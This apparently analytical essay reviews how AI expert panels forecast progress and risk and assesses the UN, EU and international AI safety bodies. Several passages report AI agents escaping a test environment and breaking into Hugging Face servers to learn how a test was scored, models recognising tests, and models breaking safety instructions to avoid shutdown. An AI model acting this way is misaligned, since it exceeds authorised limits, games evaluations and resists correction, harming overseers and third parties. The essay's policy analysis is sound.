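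The 2026 panel was also cautious about its own forecasts, warning that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The panel thinks that scaling, or building AI with ever more data and computing power, is running short of good data and becoming too expensive. It expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms and more time for reasoning. But it also says that if the pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five. These statements are compatible, but hardly any outcome would prove the panel wrong.

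### How the claims stand in late 2026

| Claim | Time horizon | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI, 2009: malicious software may come to learn and reason | None | Correct |
| AAAI, 2009: large-scale loss of control is unlikely | None | Unresolved |
| AAAI, 2009: an intelligence explosion is unlikely | None | Unresolved |
| AI100, 2016: no imminent threat to humanity | Near future | Correct |
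| AI100, 2016: machines with lasting goals of their own are unlikely | Near future | Mostly correct |
| AI100, 2016: each application needs years of specialised work | Mainly the present | Out of date by late 2022 |
| White House, 2016: AGI is at least decades away | 20 years or more | Unresolved |
| JASON, 2017: no revolution in AGI | The present | Defensible at the time, but soon out of date |
| JASON, 2017: deep networks are hard to verify | The present | Correct, and still true |
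| AI100, 2021: no takeover by superintelligent machines | None | Unresolved |

The 2009 panel deserves the most credit for its warning about malicious software. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its model to carry out most of the steps in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. In April 2026 Anthropic held back the public release of a newer model that had found security flaws in every major operating system and browser, according to the news site Infobae. The panel gave its warning more than a decade before the threat became serious, and told researchers what to do about it.

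The panel's call for research on verifying behaviour also looks wise. JASON still found such methods immature eight years later. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards removed. Two models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to, and Infobae reported that they were trying to cheat on the test.

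Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own AI agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks with little supervision, had probably been responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly looking for information on how the test was scored, not for the answers.

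This was a limited loss of control. OpenAI contained the agents, and the damage was far smaller than the catastrophes that the 2009 panel had in mind. The panel never said how large "large-scale" was, so the incident does not refute its claim. But it makes the claim harder to defend, because many agents worked together outside their authorised limits and their developer took days to find out. The 2016 claim about machines with lasting goals is easier to defend, because although the agents took a step that nobody had asked for, they did so to complete a task that people had set.

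JASON's claim about AGI became outdated sooner. In June 2017, five months after JASON's report, Google researchers described the transformer, the type of network used in systems such as ChatGPT. A single model can now translate, write software and answer medical questions, tasks that the panels of 2016 and 2017 expected to require separate systems. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that models beat human baselines on doctoral-level science questions. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the best score rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. That gain probably overstates the improvement, since OpenAI found in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

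JASON and AI100's 2016 panel underestimated general-purpose machines, but they overestimated a specialised one, the self-driving car. JASON wrote that policy limited self-driving cars more than technology did, and the AI100 panel thought such cars might soon be commonplace. Five years later they were still not in widespread use.

### The unresolved question of an intelligence explosion

AI systems already write software, including software that researchers use to build other AI systems. Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly each generation can design the next. Suppose the first redesign takes 12 months. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, the next three take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and any number of redesigns fits within two years. If the remaining improvements are harder to find and each redesign takes 50% longer than the one before, the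 fourth alone takes more than three years.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that automated research could greatly speed up AI progress even if nobody built more chips. Sceptics reply that researchers have to test their ideas in large experiments, so a shortage of computing power would slow down even a very capable AI. The 2026 panel's view that computing power is becoming too expensive gives the sceptics some support, but the panel also expects better algorithms, which favours Eth and Davidson's argument.

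Fast progress in AI is not enough to show that an intelligence explosion is happening, because people could have achieved the same progress by spending more. Better evidence would be repeated measurements, over several generations of AI systems, of how much AI speeds up research when computing power stays the same. The 2009 panel's suggestion that researchers first define different kinds of intelligence explosion is therefore still useful.

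### How well AI experts forecast progress

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) to predict AI progress on questions with clear answers. They forecast how well AI would do on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long passages). They also estimated when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

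The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to results at least as good as those that occurred.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached by June 2025 | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached by June 2025 | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached by June 2025 | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold standard in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

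An event with a 25% chance happens one time in four, so no single row shows much, but the four together show more. The outcomes were not independent, because the same advances improved all the scores. If they had been, the experts' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen. However closely the outcomes were linked, the implied chance could not be higher than the lowest of the four figures, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters.

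Both groups therefore probably underestimated progress, though the AI experts did so by less. The evidence comes from one three-year period and from tests that resemble school exams, which may be a poor guide to performance in practical work. It is also weak evidence about danger, because the institute found no clear link between how accurate forecasters were on short-term questions and how dangerous they thought AI would be in the long run.

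### Why the panels expected too little

Narrow membership does not seem enough to explain the 2009 panel's failure, although its members were AI researchers judging their own field. The 2021 panel was almost half social scientists and also failed to foresee ChatGPT, as the 2026 panel acknowledges. JASON's members came mostly from outside AI and reached much the same view as the insiders. The superforecasters had no stake in the field either, and they did worse than the experts. Adding outsiders to a panel does little to help if they get their information from the same insiders.

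The panels also shared members, a kind of narrowness that is harder to dismiss. Peter Stone, a member of the 2009 panel, chaired the 2016 panel and then the committee that set the questions for the 2021 panel. Sheila McIlraith, also on the 2009 panel, now chairs that committee. This continuity makes the reports easier to compare, but it also lets assumptions pass from one panel to the next. The 2026 panel changed its view despite this continuity.

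The 2009 panel clearly wanted to reassure the public. It met when a film about the "singularity" was due for release, and it recommended explaining to the public why scientists felt comfortable. A panel that wants to reassure people may stop looking for reasons to worry, as British officials did with mad cow disease. But JASON, which the Pentagon had not asked to reassure the public, and the forecasters of 2022, who were competing to be accurate, both underestimated coming advances in AI. The wish to reassure the public therefore probably affected the panels' tone more than their estimates.

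Extrapolation from past progress explains more of the panels' errors. In 2009 the experts had seen decades of slow progress and expected it to continue. By 2017 JASON recognized that progress was fast and called the success of deep learning "unforeseen", but it assumed that progress would stay confined to particular tasks, as it had until then. Stanford HAI's announcement of a talk by Wooldridge, *AI100* (2026), asks why the field's insiders underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. The transformer was four years old when the 2021 panel reported, so lack of information does not fully explain the errors.

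The panels' instructions also mattered, though they did not cause the errors of 2009, when the panel could look as far ahead as it liked. The AI100 panel of 2016 had to consider city life up to 2030. The Pentagon asked JASON whether breakthroughs had already happened, and JASON answered that question. Neither panel was asked how likely general-purpose systems were by a given date, or what early signs would show they were coming. Asking for early signs would have helped most, because the panels could then have revised their views when the signs appeared.

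### Whether the latest panels overstate the danger

Some critics think experts are now too alarmed about AI. Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says people often discuss the risk of human extinction without quantifiable evidence, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*. She is more concerned about specific technical dangers, such as unreliable AI in nuclear operations. Her criticism also applies to the 2026 AI100 panel's conclusion about science fiction, though it was not aimed at AI100. "Now emerging" is as vague as "not imminent", and none of the panel's 12 main conclusions gives a probability.

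The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They would rather governments made society more resilient to accidents and misuse than planned for a superintelligence. The 2026 panel found that AI's economic impact did not yet show up in national statistics or companies' returns, which is some evidence that the change will be slow.

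The July break-in is good evidence that AI agents can exceed their limits. It also shows that a developer can be wrong about whether its precautions work, because OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents. But it is poor evidence of how likely agents are to do irreparable harm. It happened during a test of hacking with the safeguards removed, and a sceptic can fairly argue that it was a failure of computer security at one company, which better isolation would have prevented.

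MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a study in which 272 experts judged that many AI risks could have catastrophic outcomes. Like "most unlikely" in the Southwood report, "could" does not specify a probability.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which forecasters estimated the chances of particular harms, including financial losses from cybercrime. For many questions they also had to consider specific scenarios of AI progress, which partly separates disagreement about how fast AI will advance from disagreement about how dangerous it would then be.

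## How today's AI advisory bodies are built, and where past failures could recur

AI100 convenes a panel about every five years, which is a long time in AI. Since 2023, governments have set up bodies that report more often. Three of these existed in December 2026: the group that writes the International AI Safety Report, a scientific panel at the United Nations, and another that advises the European Commission. The United States, home to most of the leading companies, relies on its own agencies and the companies' promises.

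### Three bodies compared

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop deep learning. About a hundred experts contribute, and around thirty countries nominate advisers who comment on drafts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a secretariat at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

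The UN General Assembly created its own panel in August 2025. The 40 members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, as co-chairs. The panel must report every year and may publish shorter "thematic briefs" in between. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel cannot set rules, and its findings do not need UN approval.

The European panel, which can have up to 60 members, is the only one of the three with a formal power. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model, but it does not have to do either.

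| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | Risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage them | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses | Advice on enforcing the AI Act; alerts |
| Who picks the experts | The chair picks writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes; the General Assembly appoints | The European Commission |
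| Money | Mainly the British government | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, plus UN staff | The EU budget |
| Access to unreleased models | None of its own | None of its own | None of its own, but the Commission can appoint members to evaluate a model |
| Disagreement | The text describes disputes in the field | "Broad consensus"; members need not endorse every point | The Act sets no rule |
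| Speed | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with briefs | Whenever it suspects a risk |
| Governments' duty to reply | None | None | None, but the Commission must tell member states what measures it takes |

### American arrangements

In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security appointed a 22-member AI Safety and Security Board, which included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with academics and civil-rights leaders. The board helped produce one set of guidelines, on using AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids. It ended after nine months, when the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees in January 2025.

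The Office of Technology Assessment was established by law, unlike the board, but it still closed after 23 years when Congress stopped funding it. The board's membership raises a different problem, which GAO described in 2004. A chief executive on such a board represents a company, and is a good source on what the industry will accept but a poor one on how dangerous its products are.

The UN also has an "AI for Good" commission, which is easy to confuse with its scientific panel. Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission* reports that Rwanda's president and the head of the software company Salesforce co-chair the commission, and that its members include the heads of Amazon and Nvidia.

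In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as focused mainly on self-regulation. According to the Associated Press, it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It does not assign any group of experts to advise the government.

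If each company hires and pays its own auditor, the auditor will be in much the same position as the FDA advisers with ties only to a drug's sponsor, who voted for the sponsor more often than other advisers did. The comparison is fair but inexact, because auditors can lose their licence or be sued for a careless report, which gives them a reason to be strict. But financial auditors check accounts against detailed standards, and nobody has agreed on comparable standards for AI.

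### What the UN panel reported in July

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel (2026) found that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the results "that developers choose to share". Models may also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. In laboratories, some have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

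Much of the report is about who controls the technology. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%. Private companies made 91% of that year's notable models. The panel also reported conflicting results on jobs. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, but Danish data showed almost no effect.

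The panel says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because by the time they have good evidence it may be too late to act. The Charney panel gave the same warning about global warming, which it said the oceans could hide for decades. But Charney's group agreed on the physics and was unsure only of the size and timing of the warming, whereas AI experts still disagree about whether machines could escape human control on a large scale.

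*Changing Climate* is a closer comparison for the UN panel's report as a whole. The committee that wrote *Changing Climate* covered seven subjects, and its members knew little about one another's chapters. The UN panel covered seven domains, from child safety to computer security, in about three months. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries, notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the IPCC takes six to seven years over each assessment and its biodiversity counterpart about three, which leaves time for several rounds of review.

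Haste may explain some weaknesses in the evidence. The panel reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. OpenAI had paid for the test's creation. Epoch AI, the institute that built it, announced in June 2026 that it had found errors in 42% of the problems. Scores on other tests also rose steeply, so the general finding stands, but the exact FrontierMath figures were already doubtful when the panel published them.

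### The vote on the members

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's artificial intelligence panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee, who it said helped manage a large state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour but asked the members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreement.

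Washington also complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, the Inquirer reported. That complaint has some merit. Three UN bodies reviewed applications from more than 2,600 people. The UN has published its criteria, including expertise and geographical balance, but it does not explain in its FAQ how the reviewers narrowed the applicants to 40.

All 40 terms on the UN panel end on 11 February 2029, so the Secretary-General could propose an entirely new list. The American vaccine committee had staggered terms, a protection the UN panel lacks, and one minister still replaced all its members. The danger is smaller at the UN because the General Assembly would have to approve the list, and no government controls a majority there.

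American opposition is the more immediate difficulty. The panel cannot require companies to provide evidence, most of the leading companies are American, and the US government thinks the panel should not exist.

### The dispute over independence

The General Assembly required candidates for the UN Scientific Panel on AI to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and to keep doing so after appointment (UN General Assembly, 2025). The UN did not publish these declarations with the panel's preliminary report in July. A week later, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the UN had also named the panel's donors without giving amounts or conditions. They wrote that this was "not evidence of capture" but was the reason the panel should itemise its interests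 and funding. Dignum disclosed that she had served on the UN body that proposed the panel.

Some members' ties to industry are public. Oweke counts four whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. One is Joëlle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). The four are a small share of the panel's 40 members, but the panel doesn't decide by vote, and members who know how the leading models work may have more influence than those who don't.

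On 25 September, a British news site published a more serious charge. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies it assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

Public documents confirm an indirect tie of this kind. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI. LawZero's early donors included Jaan Tallinn, who was also an early investor in Anthropic. The panel's own list of donors does not show what else the Omidyar Network Fund has paid for.

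None of this shows that money changed a finding. A donor to a co-chair's non-profit is further from the panel's work than an employer would be, and it is hard to say which way the donor tie would influence the findings. The finding that developers control the evidence about their own safety is unwelcome to every developer, including Anthropic. Acknowledging a conflict is also not an admission of misconduct, since the UN's rules assume that members will have interests to declare.

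WHO's 2009 influenza committee is a strong precedent because secrecy weakened its defence against the charge of commercial influence. The UN panel's members have been named publicly from the start, but their declarations of interests remain unpublished. The European panel is better designed in this respect, because the AI Act requires each member's declaration to be public. Publishing the UN panel's 40 declarations would be cheap, though it might put off a few good candidates who value their privacy.

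Tucker and colleagues also want a standing committee that can exclude members from particular topics, and pooled funding, so that no single government's money is tied to particular reports. The funding problem began with the resolution, which required the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources". When a reporter asked how the UN could do that while running out of money, António Guterres said he was sure it could find funding (United Nations). JASON had to depend on the nuclear weapons agency in 2019 for a similar reason. The comparison is weak for Germany, Japan and Spain, because none of them has a leading AI developer to protect. A larger pool would still make the loss of one donor easier for the panel to withstand.

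### What the panel chose to examine

The UN panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September, about the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in 67 days earlier. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticised both the choice of case and the panel's framing of it. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. In their view, OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal and weak limits, so the failure was one of secure design and oversight, for which a company should be liable. They argue that the panel treated it mainly as a technical problem inside the model.

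Their objection resembles Sheila Jasanoff's complaint that biologists at Asilomar defined the danger as something laboratories could contain. The analogy is fairly strong, since in both cases specialists chose the question and preferred one they knew how to answer. But the brief does attribute the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices", and it discusses liability and insurance. It also gives reasons why liability may not be enough, including that an accident could cost more than any single company can pay.

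The panel cannot study military AI, because the General Assembly confined it to civilian uses. The organisers of Asilomar also left out weapons, and the rules that followed covered only accidents. Civilian and military uses overlap more in AI, because the same model can write software for a hospital and for an army. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in other UN meetings, but no comparable scientific panel reports to those meetings.

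Even within the civilian field, much of the UN panel's mandate is not purely scientific. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that how a country should attract investment or build computing capacity is a political question. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) dealt with such questions by setting out several options and their consequences. The UN panel could do the same without breaking its rule against prescribing policy.

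### Where the old cases stop being a guide

Outsiders cannot examine an AI model that a company has not released unless the company or a government gives them access, whereas they could repeat the polyoma experiment on mice or check the Charney panel's calculations. The nearest precedent is the H5N1 dispute, in which Michael Osterholm complained that the American biosecurity board had to rely on witnesses who did the same kind of research it was judging. AI panels are in a worse position because only the developer knows what happened during a model's training, while H5N1 researchers worked in many countries.

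AI also changes faster than most of the technologies that committees have judged. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading models can complete doubled every four to seven months. The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, ten months after the first. If the trend continues, models will be able to complete tasks 2.7 to 5.7 times as long by then. Over a six-year cycle like the IPCC's, even the slower rate would make the tasks more than a thousand times as long. The trend may not last, and longer tasks do not necessarily mean greater danger, but a yearly report will often describe models that companies have already replaced.

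SAGE had the same trouble with doubling times in March 2020, although its data were days late and the UN panel's evidence may be months late. SAGE also advised ministers who could order a lockdown, whereas an AI panel advises no one with that kind of power over every developer. Individual governments can act very quickly without a panel. In June 2026 the American government made Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide, then reversed the order 18 days later, which Tucker and colleagues cite as an example of regulation by executive discretion.

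### Publishing dissent and probabilities

The September brief says that some experts consider human extinction plausible, that others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and that "no reliable estimate" of its likelihood exists. This is more candid than the single figure for forest carbon that Nierenberg's committee agreed on in 1983. But a reader cannot tell from the brief whether the two groups are equal in size, or what "plausible" means.

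The UN panel could report how many members hold each view and publish the reasons on each side. The American biosecurity board did this in 2012 over Ron Fouchier's bird-flu paper. That case shows that a board can publish a split quickly, but not that publishing it improves decisions. The main objection is that companies and ministers would quote whichever member suited them. Some members of the UN panel may also fear their own governments, which could make a signed dissent dangerous or insincere. Publishing the numbers and reasons without names would avoid most of these problems.

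Members' probability estimates would provide more information. Suppose the 40 members privately estimate the chance of some catastrophe, and 22 say 0.1%, 12 say 5% and 6 say 30%. The median estimate is 0.1%, but the average is about 6%. If a precaution is worth taking when the chance is above 1%, the panel would advise against it based on the median and for it based on the average, so it should publish all the estimates.

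Nobody could score these estimates in time to learn from them, so the panel would also need to forecast events whose outcomes will be known within a year or two, such as whether an AI agent again breaks into another company's computers. Cooke's work on test questions suggests that weighting experts by such results modestly improves a group's estimates. Those results would not show who is right about extinction, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between short-term accuracy and views on the long-run danger.

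Critics of numerical risk estimates worry that journalists will report a guess as a finding, as happened with SAGE's worst-case scenarios. But if a report only calls a risk "plausible", officials will supply a figure of their own, which is also a guess.

### Second panels and independent testing

Governments could put the same question to two panels with no members in common. This nearly happened with the H5N1 papers in early 2012. Without the WHO meeting, the American board's unanimous first answer would have looked like settled science. One case is weak evidence, though, and the two meetings also had different tasks.

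The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel cover many of the same topics, but they are poor checks on each other because Bengio leads both and both depend on the same published research. A useful second panel would need a different chair and, if possible, its own evidence. It would roughly double the cost and compete for a small number of qualified people. Governments might also pick whichever panel's answer they preferred, although they would at least have to do so in public.

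Independent access to models would address a more basic weakness. According to the UN panel, AI lacks the rigorous outside assessment that medicines and aircraft undergo before the public is exposed to them. Even that kind of assessment can miss serious safety problems, which often emerged in drugs the FDA had approved after seeing their trial data.

Tests are especially weak at ruling out rare behaviour. If evaluators run an agent 300 times and it never tries to escape, the true rate could still be as high as 1% per run (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, a million runs a day would produce about 10,000 escape attempts. The result is even weaker evidence if the model recognises the test. The UN panel suggests that evaluators with deeper access could examine a model's internal workings for signs of dishonesty, though this method is still experimental.

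Access also creates risks. Each extra organisation that holds a dangerous model is another place from which someone could steal it. Evaluators who depend on a company's permission for access may soften their conclusions to keep it. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure. Security clearances like those of JASON's members could limit leaks, but they would exclude many of the foreign scientists on an international panel.

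According to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), Guterres used a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026 to call for a multilateral framework on AI risks by the following year, with independent oversight. He also wanted comparable assessments and a way to share lessons from serious incidents. Sharing incident reports is probably the easiest of these, because companies can do it without letting anyone test their models. It has also worked before, when the American nuclear regulator searched power plant reports for near misses because there had been too few meltdowns to study.

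### Review dates and replies from governments

The advisers on swine influenza in 1976 and on mad cow disease in 1989 never specified what would change their minds. AI panels could easily do so. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that each of the UN panel's working groups publish a report and update it six months later, with extra reports on urgent topics. The UN panel's briefs partly follow this model.

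Fixed review dates suit AI less well than they suited influenza, which has a season. A panel could also name events that would trigger a review, such as an agent copying itself to computers outside its developer's control. Frequent updates add work for members who have other jobs, and Oweke notes that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. Repeated small revisions may also make readers think the experts are undecided, but the reassurance over British beef suggests that refusing to revise is worse.

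The last proposal is to require governments to respond in writing to the advice they receive. American law already requires this for presidential advisory committees, but it allows a year, which is far too long for AI. The principle is still useful because a written reply shows whether officials rejected the advice or never considered it. There is little evidence that such replies change decisions. Officials can write replies with no substance, and a government that dislikes having to respond may stop asking for advice.

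A duty to answer expert alerts publicly would be easiest to add in the European Union, where the Commission receives the EU panel's alerts and has the power to act on them. It could publish its answer to each alert within 30 days, for example, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The UN panel reports to 193 governments, most of which have no leading AI company to regulate. The most important reply would come from the United States, which voted against appointing the UN panel.
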